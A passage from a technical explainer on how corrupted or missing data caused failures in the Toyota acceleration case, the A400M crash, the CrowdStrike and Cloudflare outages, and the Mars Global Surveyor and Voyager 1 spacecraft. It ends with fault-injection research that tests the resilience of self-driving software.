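| On neither pedal | Idle, unless she released the accelerator only milliseconds earlier | The brakes stop the car normally, or the brake echo check closes the throttle |

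In every row, she could have stopped the car. Barr's explanation requires the brake echo check to have failed while the throttle was open. He testified that the check was not completely reliable, but he gave the jury no specific reason and referred to his written report, which is not public. The check worked as designed in every test he discussed.

Cummings also argued that the two vehicle tests did not resemble the crash. Barr accepted that Bookout was not using cruise control, which rules out a repeat of the 68 mph test. In the 45 mph test, the driver had been pressing the brake and accelerator together for 20 seconds when Task X stopped running, and Barr assumed that Bookout had not done this.

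In Barr's second version of events, the throttle did not need to be open beforehand. Memory corruption would kill Task X and also change the throttle command to a large value. He compared corruption to a ricocheting bullet that can damage several places. This version avoids the problem in the middle row of the table, because the throttle could open while Bookout's foot was already on the brake. The echo check would then do nothing unless she released the pedal completely, and Barr noted that many people don't release it completely when they pump the brakes.

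But Barr's scenario needs two corrupted values, one that stops Task X and one that changes the throttle command. While Task X is running, it recalculates the throttle command every 8 milliseconds, so it would replace a corrupted command almost at once. If Task X dies but the command is not corrupted, the throttle stays where it was. Cummings pointed out that Barr had no evidence that either value was ever corrupted, no specific bug that would corrupt them, and no evidence that they were close together in memory. A software fault that overwrites a large area of memory could change both. A single flipped bit could do so only by setting off further corruption, and Barr did not explain how that would happen.

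Cummings had not seen the source code and relied on Barr's public testimony and slides. The plaintiffs had hired Barr and Koopman, and car manufacturers hired Cummings's company after he had reviewed Barr's material, so each of the three had professional ties to one side of such disputes.

Koopman published a reply to Cummings in 2017. In a mailing-list discussion of the reply, *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, one engineer objected that Cummings was in effect demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, which civil courts do not require. He added that Toyota had every chance to challenge the evidence in court.

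Cummings stated the civil standard correctly, and the objection doesn't address his analysis of the pedals, but it does show a limit of his argument. Every explanation of a rare crash is unlikely in advance, so he would have to show that Barr's is less likely than the alternatives, not just that it requires an unlikely combination of events. NASA found that drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal but could not estimate how often, and pedal error would also have to account for the skid marks and the witness evidence.

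### What the evidence supports

There is good evidence that a flipped bit could stop Task X. The task table had one bit per task, and both of the plaintiffs' experts said the memory had no error-correcting code (ECC) to repair a flipped bit. Cummings objected that nobody had shown such a flip happening in a Camry, but that objection concerns how often flips happen, not whether one could stop the task. Independent engineers still can't check the code.

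There is also strong evidence that the design did not fully contain this kind of fault. Toyota put the throttle calculation and the main fail-safes in the same task, and in tests cars continued to accelerate after that task stopped running. The brake echo check ran on a separate chip and should have been enough in many situations. But it depended on what the driver did next, and it could fail to act if the driver was already braking.

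Nobody has shown that a bit flip caused the crash that killed Barbara Schwarz. Barr concluded that Task X had probably stopped, but he left open whether a particle or a software bug was responsible. The verdict does not settle this, because the jury could hold Toyota liable for a defective design without identifying what had corrupted the memory. A lone bit flip is one of the harder electronic causes to defend, because it could have stopped Task X but would not by itself have opened a closed throttle.

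## Missing and malformed files: the A400M crash and the CrowdStrike outage

An Airbus A400M, a four-engine military transport, crashed near Seville on 9 May 2015 after a failed software installation erased data from three of its engine computers. Four of the six crew died. On 19 July 2024, a new configuration file for CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a program ran normally until it needed a missing value, and nobody suspects that a bit flip was involved.

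### What the engine computers were missing

The A400M was on a test flight before delivery to Turkey. Each engine turns a propeller and has its own computer, which converts the pilots' lever movements into engine settings. This requires a measurement of the engine's torque, the turning force on the shaft. Torque multiplied by the shaft's speed gives the power going to the propeller. The BBC's *Fatal A400M crash linked to data-wipe mistake* explains that the computers use files called torque calibration parameters to interpret the torque sensors' readings.

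One way to measure an engine's torque is to measure how far its shaft twists under load, a method the manufacturer Garrett AiResearch studied for the US Army. For small twists, torque equals the angle of twist multiplied by a constant that depends on the shaft's stiffness. Two shafts made to the same drawing differ slightly, so each engine needs its own constant. Without that constant, the torque can't be calculated from the angle.

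The A400M's parameters are also unique to each engine, according to Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe*, and the engine computers can't work without them. If a program treated a missing constant as zero, it would calculate zero torque at full power and might add fuel to an engine already at its limit. This could be dangerous because many turboprops can produce more torque than the airframe allows (Napert, 1998, *TPE331 strain gage torque system*).

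### A failed installation and a late warning

In 2017, Spanish military investigators completed a confidential report on the crash. Hepher (2017), in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*, described extracts from it for Reuters. When Airbus workers installed the engine software on the ground, the installation failed and wiped the data files for three engines. The next upload did not restore them.

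The pilots had no sign of this before take-off. A safety document seen by Reuters showed that the first cockpit alert would come when the aircraft was 400 feet in the air. The design had been like this since the A400M first flew in 2009. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that regulators had reviewed it in 2014 and approved it because a failure was unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks.

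In October 2014, the engine makers warned Airbus and EASA that installation errors could erase engine data, and that technicians might not be alerted before take-off. The investigators attributed the loss in Seville to a technical problem rather than the human error described in the warning, but a check before take-off would have caught the missing files in either case. They found that the measures taken after the warning "were not sufficient" and that the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis of the installation process.

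Airbus and Europrop International, the consortium that makes the engines, disagree about who should have installed the software. Europrop says that under civil aviation rules, its own staff should have done it with their equipment. Airbus says military rules gave it the authority to install the software. Hepher reported that Spanish officials sided with Airbus.

### Power stuck high, then stuck low

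Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators*, issued in June 2015, describes what the flight recorders showed. After lift-off, the power of engines 1, 2 and 3 froze and did not respond normally to the crew, while engine 4 did respond. When the crew moved the levers to "flight idle", the lowest power setting in flight, the three engines' power fell to that level and stayed there for the rest of the flight, although the crew tried to restore it. Every other system worked normally.

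The statement doesn't give the level at which the power first froze, but three people familiar with the inquiry told Hepher it was the maximum. In their account, air traffic controllers ordered the crew to stay at 1,500 feet while the engines were driving the aircraft higher and faster. The crew reduced thrust to comply, unaware that the faulty engines could now run only at full power or idle, and could not return to full power once idling.

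Some experts have argued that the pilots could have ignored the controllers and climbed to a safer height before reducing the power. That would have been the better choice for a crew that knew it could reduce the power only once. The investigators found that the pilots had no training for this situation and that the aircraft's troubleshooting system did not help them.

Much of this account rests on leaks, but Airbus has publicly confirmed how the engines behaved and said it was consistent with the problem behind its alert of 19 May 2015. In that alert, Airbus told operators to check every engine's control computer, according to DW's *Airbus orders A400M engine checks* (2015). Airbus also attributed the crash to incorrect installation of engine software, according to AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015). Its strategy chief, Marwan Lahoud, described a "serious final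 assembly quality problem" in an interview quoted in DW's *Did computer bug cause A400M crash?* (2015).

The evidence for the erased parameters and the 2014 warning comes from extracts of the confidential report and from unnamed people. The 400-foot warning comes from the leaked safety document. The maximum power setting and the controllers' order have the weakest support because the three unnamed people are the only sources for them. Still, the leaks from 2015 and 2017 agree with each other and with what Airbus has confirmed.

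### What a controller should do without its data

The engine computers apparently responded as designed. The A400M's designers wanted to prevent an out-of-control engine from powering back up and causing further damage. This makes sense for a single engine, because a four-engine aircraft can fly on three, and an engine that surges without a command may be more dangerous than one stuck at idle. On this flight, the same protection left the crew with one working engine. Someone who knew the project told Reuters that nobody had foreseen such a problem in three engines at once.

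Designers could dismiss the possibility of three engines losing their data together if they assumed that the losses were independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its data. If the losses are independent, the chance of exactly three engines out of four losing theirs is about 4 × (1/10,000)³, or four in a trillion. But if one installation in 10,000 wipes the data from three engines, that outcome is 25 million times more likely. Separate computers do not protect against a fault in an installation process they share, just as voting among computers does not protect against a fault in a sensor they share.

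No single response to missing data is safe in every situation.

| Response | Where it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | On the ground, where it costs only a delay | Stopping an engine that is already needed in flight |
| Hold the last setting | For a short time, while the computer looks for another source | The setting soon becomes wrong for the flight |
| Go to idle and stay there | In flight, if the other engines work | Several engines doing it together |
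| Use a typical calibration | In flight, with a wide margin below the torque limit | Less accurate control, and possible damage if the margin is too small |

The A400M's files were already missing before take-off, so the obvious time to act was on the ground, where an engine that failed to start would have harmed nobody. Once the aircraft was airborne, the right response for each engine depended on the other three. Designers could allow only one engine to lock at idle, but the engine computers would then have to exchange data, and a fault in that exchange could affect all four engines.

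After the crash, EASA sent operators an unpublished directive. People familiar with it told Reuters that it warned of "reduced control of an aeroplane" if two or more engines lost their data. They also said European buyers had orders not to use the Airbus computer system that had carried out the installation. AIN reported that Airbus checked every delivered A400M and found no similar fault.

### The 21st field

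CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early during start-up to catch malware that also starts early. If an ordinary program tries to read an invalid memory address, Windows usually stops only that program, but if a kernel driver does so, Windows stops the whole computer.

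CrowdStrike sends the driver new detection patterns in configuration files it calls channel files, so it can respond to a new attack without changing the program. In February 2024, it added a way to detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of the new patterns listed 21 input fields, but the driver's code supplied only 20 values.

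CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the same error the other way round, with a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21. The file could contain patterns for 21 fields, but the driver had only 20 values to compare with them.

The error had no effect for five months. Every early channel file had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in its 21st field, so the driver never needed to read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there. CrowdStrike released one such file in March and three in April, and all four worked.

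On 19 July, the sequence was different:

1. CrowdStrike issued a version of Channel File 291 with a specific pattern in the 21st field.
2. Its validation program compared the file with the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed it.
3. When Windows next reported named-pipe activity, the driver prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input.
4. To test the 21st field, the driver read the eight bytes just after the end of the list as if they were another address.
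5. The driver checked only that this address was not zero, then tried to read from it. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

The crash record that CrowdStrike published shows where the false address came from. The memory just after the list held the driver's record of the first input. Four of the eight bytes that the driver read as an address contained the number 106, apparently the length of that input's text. The driver had used a correct length as part of an address, and no bit had changed since the software wrote it.

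More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. They crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were online.

### A valid checksum on a bad file

Channel File 291 reached customers as CrowdStrike had sent it, although an early theory was that it had become corrupted on the way. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, a later post about the incident, describes the company's protections against tampering with channel files, which include checksum validation. These could not have stopped the file, since nobody had tampered with it and it would have passed a checksum.

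Error-correcting memory and triple copies would not have helped in the CrowdStrike outage either, because all three copies of the file would have contained the same pattern that crashed the driver. Strictly speaking, the outage involved no data corruption, since the data never changed. In the A400M crash, the installation had erased the engine data.

A similar failure hit Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, on 18 November 2025. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it examines. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that built the file began returning duplicate rows. The file normally listed about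 60 features, but the bad version exceeded the program's limit of 200.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic-handling program. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked many real visitors. A customer looking only for crashes would have missed this second failure. The outage affected X, OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others, according to Cisco ThousandEyes (2025).

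### Validation at the point of use

CrowdStrike validated the file before releasing it, but against a definition that listed 21 values when the driver supplied only 20. A bounds check in the driver, comparing the requested position with the length of the actual list just before the read, would have rejected position 21 regardless of the definition. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July, along with a test that the file and the driver agree on the number of inputs. It also corrected the code to supply all 21 values and changed its build tools to catch such mismatches before releasing a driver.

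Although the driver was certified, it still needed to check each channel file when it read it. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows version of its software to Microsoft's certification tests, which use the channel files current at the time. A file issued months later can make the same certified program follow a code path that nobody tested.

A program also needs a sensible way to respond when data fails a check. Cloudflare's new program detected that there were too many features, but its code had no way to handle the resulting error, so the program stopped. It could have kept the features it already had, or let traffic through without bot scores. CrowdStrike's driver could likewise skip one faulty pattern and report it, which would disable one method of detection but keep the computer running. Cloudflare has since begun to check configuration files that it generates itself as strictly as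 files from users, and to add more switches for turning off a faulty software feature across its network.

The A400M needed a check that every engine's parameters were installed and were the right ones for that engine. Comparing the installed program with the original would have shown only that the program was intact, because the missing data were in separate files.

### Staged release

Some faults will pass every check, so engineers limit how many machines receive a change at once. In a staged release, they send the change to a small group first, watch for crashes and other problems, and then extend it to larger groups. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its detection patterns, with a waiting period at each stage. Customers can now also choose when and where to install these updates.

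If CrowdStrike had sent Channel File 291 to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, the outage would have hit about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Releasing an update in stages works well for a fault like this, which appears quickly on almost every machine, but less well for rare faults. If a fault affects one machine in 100,000, a first group of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected machine.

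Waiting also leaves customers in the later groups without the new protection for longer, and both companies send updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. But even a pause of a few minutes can be enough to catch a file that crashes a computer on first use.

The equivalent on the A400M would have been to update one engine's computer, then confirm that the engine had all its data and responded to its lever before updating the next. If the update had wiped the first engine's data, this check would have revealed the loss while the other three engines' data was still intact.

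### Falling back to the last good file

Cloudflare ended its outage by stopping production of new feature files and sending out an old one known to work. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and everything had recovered by 17:06. Much of the delay came from finding the cause. Engineers initially suspected an attack. At first, only part of the database produced bad files, so a good file sometimes replaced a bad one and the network recovered for a few minutes before failing again.

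A computer that crashes during start-up may not stay running long enough to download a corrected file, so it needs a way to recover by itself. One method is to keep the previous file and set a marker in permanent storage before loading a new one. The program clears the marker after it has run normally for a while. If the marker is still set when the computer restarts, the program loads the old file, because the new one probably caused the crash. Security software would then use slightly outdated patterns until someone fixed the new file.

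The old file must still work with the program that reads it. Cloudflare could reuse a feature file from earlier the same day because the program hadn't changed. After a major software update, an older file may have the wrong number of fields, in which case the machine has to go back to the old program too.

An installer can write new software and data to a spare area, check that everything is there, and only then switch over. If the installation fails partway, the old copy remains in use. On the A400M, the calibration data was specific to each engine and didn't need to change with the software. A saved copy of each engine's data would have been enough to restore it, provided the installer checked for the files before marking the installation complete.

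## Memory corruption in two spacecraft: Mars Global Surveyor and Voyager 1

In June 2006, engineers sent a small correction to the wrong memory address on Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter. The orbiter flew normally for five months. Then a routine command exposed the error, and the spacecraft's automatic safety response left it without power within half a day. In November 2023, Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, lost the use of about 3% of the memory in one of its computers. Five months later, engineers had it sending readable data again. Nobody could physically repair either spacecraft, so the outcome depended on how each one responded automatically and how long people had to help.

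### A harmless mismatch and a harmful correction

Mars Global Surveyor left Earth in 1996 and worked at Mars for longer than any spacecraft before it. It had two redundant control systems, and its operators at Lockheed Martin in Denver meant to keep the settings in both identical. One setting was the direction in which the high-gain antenna, which sent data to Earth, would point in contingency mode. The spacecraft entered this mode when it detected a serious fault. Engineers had to update the direction from time to time.

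An internal review board traced the loss to one of these updates, made in September 2005. According to the board's preliminary report, NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), engineers updated the two control systems at different times and entered the angle with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to affect the antenna, but the two memories no longer matched. A full memory readout later revealed the mismatch, and the team set out to remove it.

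In June 2006, the team specified the wrong memory addresses for the correction, and the new data overwrote two independent parameters. One limited how far the solar arrays could turn, and the other set the antenna's direction in contingency mode.

Engineers would have had to compare the whole memory with an independent list of what each address should contain to catch this mistake. Error-correcting memory could not have caught it. Reading back the addresses named in the command would not have helped either, because the new data was at those addresses.

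The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the error. The mission had already had trouble with a poorly reviewed software change in 1997, when engineers installed new ground software a day early and it was incompatible with the software on board. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1998) records that the spacecraft repeated an engine burn it should have made once.

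### Why nobody noticed for five months

The two wrong values had no effect during five months of normal flight because the spacecraft did not need to use them. The limits on the solar arrays mattered only when a command would turn an array too far. John McNamee, a NASA manager for Mars exploration, told scientists in January 2007 that this happened "as the geometry evolved", according to SpaceNews. The antenna direction mattered only in contingency mode.

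Corruption in rarely used data can go unnoticed for years unless someone checks for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a spacecraft enters contingency mode at random about once every two years, and that a setting for that mode becomes corrupted at a random moment. If engineers compare the stored settings with a master copy every month, there is about a 2% chance that the spacecraft will use the corrupted setting before the next comparison. With yearly comparisons, the chance is about 21%.

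This calculation assumes that the corruption and the emergency are independent. But on Mars Global Surveyor, one corrupted value caused the emergency, during which the spacecraft needed a second value that was also corrupted.

### The last contact

On 2 November 2006, controllers commanded the solar arrays to turn away from the Sun to control the spacecraft's temperature. With the limits disabled, one array turned until it hit the hard stop at the physical end of its range. The spacecraft's fault protection classified the array's joint as jammed, switched to the backup drive controller, and put the spacecraft into contingency mode.

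During a scheduled 13-minute contact, mission controllers received many alarms. But the data showed the array turning freely under the backup controller, and nothing indicated that the mission was in immediate danger. The operations team called in engineers to troubleshoot. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers on Earth did not detect the normal signal.

According to the board's reconstruction, the contingency orientation had exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight, and it overheated. A full battery turns further charging current into heat, so a high temperature can indicate overcharging. The power management software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery early on every orbit. The second battery continued to charge, but not enough to supply the load that both batteries normally shared.

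Meanwhile, the other corrupted value pointed the antenna away from Earth, even though the spacecraft was in the right orientation to communicate. The controllers couldn't see that a battery was overheating, and none of their commands restored contact. The board estimated in its report that the spacecraft lost all function within five or six orbits, or 10 to 12 hours. In a press release issued the same day, NASA JPL, which managed the mission, wrote that depleted batteries had probably left the orbiter unable to control its orientation within 11 hours.

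The search continued for almost three months. Two other Mars orbiters tried and failed to photograph the spacecraft, and NASA ended its recovery efforts on 28 January 2007.

The evidence for the first part of this account is better than for the last. Engineers knew what they had sent in June and what the spacecraft reported on 2 November, but they received no battery data afterwards, so the board called the incorrect upload the "likely" cause. The only evidence from the silent hours is a signal from the orbiter, too weak for the main receivers, that radio science equipment on Earth recorded during a pre-programmed observation. A spacecraft still transmitting with its antenna pointed away from Earth would produce such a signal.

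### When a fail-safe trusts corrupted data

The corrupted limit led the software to conclude wrongly that the array had jammed. The response to that diagnosis heated the battery, which led the software to conclude, also wrongly, that the battery was overcharged. Each automatic response made some sense for the fault the software had inferred, since a spacecraft with a jammed array may need a new orientation, and software should stop charging an overcharged battery.

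The corrupted data was only partly to blame. The contingency orientation was unsafe for the battery because the programmed response did not check for overheating, so a real array jam might have caused the same problem. In that case, though, the antenna would have pointed at Earth, and controllers would have had several hours to see the rising temperature and turn the spacecraft. The corruption was so damaging because it triggered an unsafe response and also prevented controllers from overriding it.

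A fail-safe runs when something has already gone wrong, so it should check its stored settings before using them. Designers can keep some of these settings in read-only memory, but not an antenna direction that needs regular updates. That setting needs its own protection, such as comparing its value in the two control systems before use. A fallback that doesn't need the setting also helps. For example, a spacecraft that receives no signal from Earth for a set time could sweep its antenna through a range of directions. Sweeping uses power, so the spacecraft would have to begin before its batteries ran low.

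### The board's recommendations

The board made ten key recommendations, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007). They dealt with operating procedures, weaknesses in the spacecraft's design, and the risks of saving money late in a long mission. NASA JPL's press release gave two examples that applied to other missions:

- Engineers should review all non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them.
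- They should evaluate contingency modes for the risk of overheating.

The board also said that engineers should have checked periodically whether the control parameters still suited the spacecraft's condition. It criticised the data sent to Earth for containing too little information about the cause of the first fault. NASA had extended the mission four times while reducing its budget and staff. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but it thought such cuts could increase risk and noted that nobody had assessed the risks of staff turnover.

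### Voyager 1 stops making sense

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, has three onboard computers. One of them, the flight data subsystem, combines science measurements with engineering data about the spacecraft's health and packages them for transmission. On 14 November 2023, the spacecraft stopped sending readable data. Its radio signal remained steady but carried a repeating pattern of ones and zeros, according to NASA's *Introducing the Voyager Mission Blog*. Voyager 1 still received and carried out commands.

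Engineers traced the problem to Voyager 1's flight data computer and restarted it, but the data remained unusable. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, told Michigan Public (2024) that it was "a serious problem". The team had lost the engineering data that would normally help explain a fault, and a signal took 22.5 hours each way. Engineers also had to consult decades-old documents to work out what a new command might do.

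On 1 March 2024, Voyager 1's engineers sent a command they called a "poke", which prompted the computer to try different sequences in its software in case one of them bypassed a corrupted section. Two days later, part of the incoming signal looked different. It was still not in the usual format, but an engineer at the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas, decoded it. By 10 March, the team knew it contained a readout of the computer's entire memory, according to NASA (2024).

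The team planned to compare this readout with one from before the fault. Any difference would be either a value that changes in normal use or a possible sign of damage. In April, NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reported that about 3% of the memory was corrupted and that the team suspected a single failed chip. The chip had stored some of the computer's program code, which a restart could not recover.

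NASA could not determine why the chip had failed. An energetic particle might have hit it, or it might have worn out after 46 years. Even if a particle was responsible, the failure was not a single event upset, because the chip did not recover. Voyager 2 had a much simpler fault in 2010, when a single flipped bit in its flight data computer garbled the science data. Engineers reset the bit, and the data returned to normal.

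### Moving a program in pieces

To repair Voyager 1, engineers had to store the lost code elsewhere in the same memory. No free space was large enough for all of it, so they divided the code into sections, as NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) explains. They then had to make the sections work together and update every reference to the code's old location.

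An invented example shows what this involves. Suppose a routine of 90 instructions, one per address, was stored at addresses 500 to 589. The largest free spaces start at addresses 100 and 300 and hold 40 instructions each, and a smaller one starts at 700. The engineers could divide the routine like this:

| Part of the routine | Old addresses | New addresses | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
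| First 39 instructions | 500–538 | 100–138 | At 139: go to 300 |
| Next 39 instructions | 539–577 | 300–338 | At 339: go to 700 |
| Last 12 instructions | 578–589 | 700–711 | None |

The two extra instructions carry the program across the gaps. The engineers also have to correct the addresses inside the routine, so an instruction that used to jump back to 510 must now jump to 110. Any other program that starts the routine at 500 must now start it at 100. The repair requires many new addresses, and a wrong address had already led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. If the engineers miss one reference on Voyager 1, the computer will go back to the failed chip for its next instruction.

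On 18 April, the Voyager team sent the first piece of code, which packages engineering data, to its new location. The reply reached Earth on 20 April, and the team could check the spacecraft's health for the first time in five months before moving the rest of the code. After further commands on 17 May, two of the four working science instruments returned usable data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Science Data from Two Instruments* (2024). Normal science operations resumed by June.

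### Why engineers could save Voyager 1

Voyager 1 stayed stable after its memory failed. A separate computer, which still worked, kept its antenna pointed at Earth. The flight data computer's failure corrupted its messages but did not turn the spacecraft or shut down its power. The engineers could therefore try a command, see that it had failed and try another. On Mars Global Surveyor, the automatic response changed the spacecraft's orientation, and the situation got worse with every orbit.

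This separation had also helped in 2022, when the pointing computer itself sent garbled reports although it was operating normally. NASA JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA's Voyager 1* explains that the pointing computer had begun sending its data through another onboard computer that had stopped working years earlier. The rest of the spacecraft remained healthy while engineers found the fault.

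Voyager 1's full memory readout let the team identify the damaged section. Engineers had also used a memory readout to find the harmless mismatch on Mars Global Surveyor, but once that spacecraft's antenna pointed the wrong way, no readout could reach them. Voyager's engineers also needed enough total free memory to hold the lost code. Otherwise, they would have had to delete working code to make room.

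The team also needed 158 days to restore readable data, enough time for at most 84 commands if it waited for each reply before sending the next. If Voyager 1 had had only 11 hours of power left, it would have failed before the first command arrived.

### Voyager 1 in late 2026

On 14 November 2026, exactly three years after the earlier fault began, Voyager 1's team learned that the spacecraft had again stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). It now transmits only a carrier signal, the radio wave that normally has data encoded in it. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) reported that Dodd compared the fault to the one in 2023 and was confident that data would return. A signal now takes a day to travel each way.

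NASA has not announced a cause, so it is unknown whether memory has failed again. On 27 November, it wrote that its team was still diagnosing the problem. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the spacecraft also went silent for 48 hours in October and then resumed sending data by itself. That recovery would be surprising if a memory chip had failed permanently, but the two interruptions may have different causes.

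The strong carrier signal suggests that the antenna still points at Earth, so engineers probably have time to experiment again. But they have less power now. In April 2026 they switched off another instrument to save electricity, leaving two running. If a second memory chip has failed, they may also have less room for a repair, because the code they moved in 2024 fills some of the spare memory.

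## Injecting errors into self-driving software

To learn how data corruption affects self-driving software before it happens on the road, researchers run the software in a simulator, corrupt a value on purpose, and watch whether the simulated car crashes, leaves its lane or gets too close to the car ahead. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two carefully chosen bits in a driver-assistance system, and the car had an accident in 342 of 400 runs. When they flipped two random bits instead, it had none. These results don't measure how likely a crash is on a real road.

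### Two bits in OpenPilot

The system was OpenPilot, open-source software that can steer, accelerate and brake more than 250 car models while the driver supervises. A neural network called Supercombo predicts the lane lines, the position of the car ahead and the path to follow from camera images. Its predictions depend on its weights, millions of learned numbers that stay in memory throughout the drive. Conventional control software then turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

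Zhao and colleagues connected OpenPilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA supplied the sensor data, OpenPilot sent back commands, and the car's movement changed the next camera images. A test on recorded video could have shown that a flip changed the predicted path, but not whether the car would recover.

Each run lasted up to a minute. The car started at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another car. Then the road curved, the traffic slowed to 20 mph, an obstacle forced a full stop, or another car cut in. The researchers tested five kinds of fault (speeding up, steering left, steering right, and speeding up while steering either way) 20 times in each of these four scenarios.

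They couldn't try every possible flip. In 2024, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, counted about 5.8 million weights of 32 bits each in Supercombo. That allows about 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits of one weight, and testing each for a minute would take more than 5,000 years. So Zhao and colleagues narrowed the search:

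1. They ranked the weights by how much each contributed to the accuracy of the predicted path on recorded drives, and kept the top 100.
2. They flipped the candidate bits in those weights one at a time and measured how far the predicted path moved in the direction they wanted, such as sideways for a steering fault.
3. They kept the bit with the largest effect, then looked for the second bit in the same way.

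Most of the chosen bits held a weight's sign or its exponent, which sets the number's scale.

A separate program triggered an acceleration fault when the car was closing on the one ahead and its headway, the gap divided by its own speed, fell below a limit. With the paper's example limit of 2.5 seconds, a car at 35 mph would reach the limit at a gap of about 39 metres. The program triggered a steering fault when the car was moving and already near the lane line on the side the fault would steer it toward.

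### Chosen bits against random bits

The table shows the share of runs with each outcome. A run could include both hazards, but it ended at the first accident.

| Bits flipped | Moment | Too close to car ahead | Out of lane | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice from the 20 top-ranked weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Found by the search | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
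| Found by the search | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

Choosing which bits to flip made far more difference than choosing when to flip them. This is partly because the "random" moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already moving fast and close to the one ahead. Also, a flipped weight stays wrong, so a fault that starts too early is still present when the situation becomes dangerous. Choosing the moment mainly shortened the time to an accident, from 6.9 seconds to 5.1.

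Zhao and colleagues report that their method found 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the best alternative. The figure matches a ratio of hazard rates, (42.25 + 76) / (3 + 1), so it doesn't count distinct faults. The comparison also favours their method, which could flip both sign and exponent bits, while the alternatives flipped only sign bits. Still, the gap between 3% and 85.5% is too large for these details to easily explain. The method also worked on a newer version of OpenPilot with a redesigned network, where 27.5% of runs ended in a collision.

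### The dangerous moment

Timing matters much more when the error is brief. Researchers at the University of Illinois and NVIDIA began studying this in 2019 with a tool called Kayotee. It could flip bits in the processor, corrupt values passing between parts of the software, or change the final commands to the car (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, *Kayotee*, 2019). Comparing the effects of these three kinds of error would show where errors disappeared. The researchers published no numerical results because the driving system belonged to NVIDIA.

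Many of the same researchers did publish numbers for a second tool, in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019). They tested NVIDIA's software and Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. They defined a car's safety margin as the distance it could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop. They called a fault critical if it reduced a positive margin to zero or below.

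In one example, a car is accelerating at motorway speed when another car moves into its lane, cutting the margin from 20 metres to 2. At that instant, a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. If the same fault had occurred a moment earlier, the car would have had a margin of 20 metres.

Such moments are hard to find. The team had 41 types of fault to test, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, at 2,400 moments in each driving scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, trying every combination in one scenario would have taken 615 days. Instead, they trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each value in the software depends on others. For every moment in a recorded fault-free run, the network predicted how a given fault would change the car's motion one step later, and the team used this prediction to calculate the new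 margin.

This method picked out 561 critical faults in Apollo in under four hours. Simulating them took about another 54 hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard, nearly always a collision involving a pedestrian. For each fault, the researchers replaced a whole value with an extreme or wrong one rather than flipping a single bit. A bit flip might or might not be able to produce the same value.

The 460 hazards came from only 68 of 7,200 moments. In the scenario where no other vehicle shared the car's lane, the search found no critical faults. In the other scenarios, the car was vulnerable when its software first detected a pedestrian, when it started to brake, and on bends where it had no car to follow.

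By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. The 460 hazards amount to about one in 640 of all combinations of fault and moment, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have found about eight. But the random trials differed from the targeted ones in more than the choice of moment. They included bit flips in the processor and random values as well as extreme ones, and many used NVIDIA's software rather than Apollo.

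### Why most errors disappear

Jha and colleagues also flipped random bits in the results of graphics processor instructions while NVIDIA's software was driving. Of 2,400 injections, 1.9% silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and about 7% made the software crash or hang. None put the car in danger, although a real car would need a backup computer to take over when the software crashed or hung.

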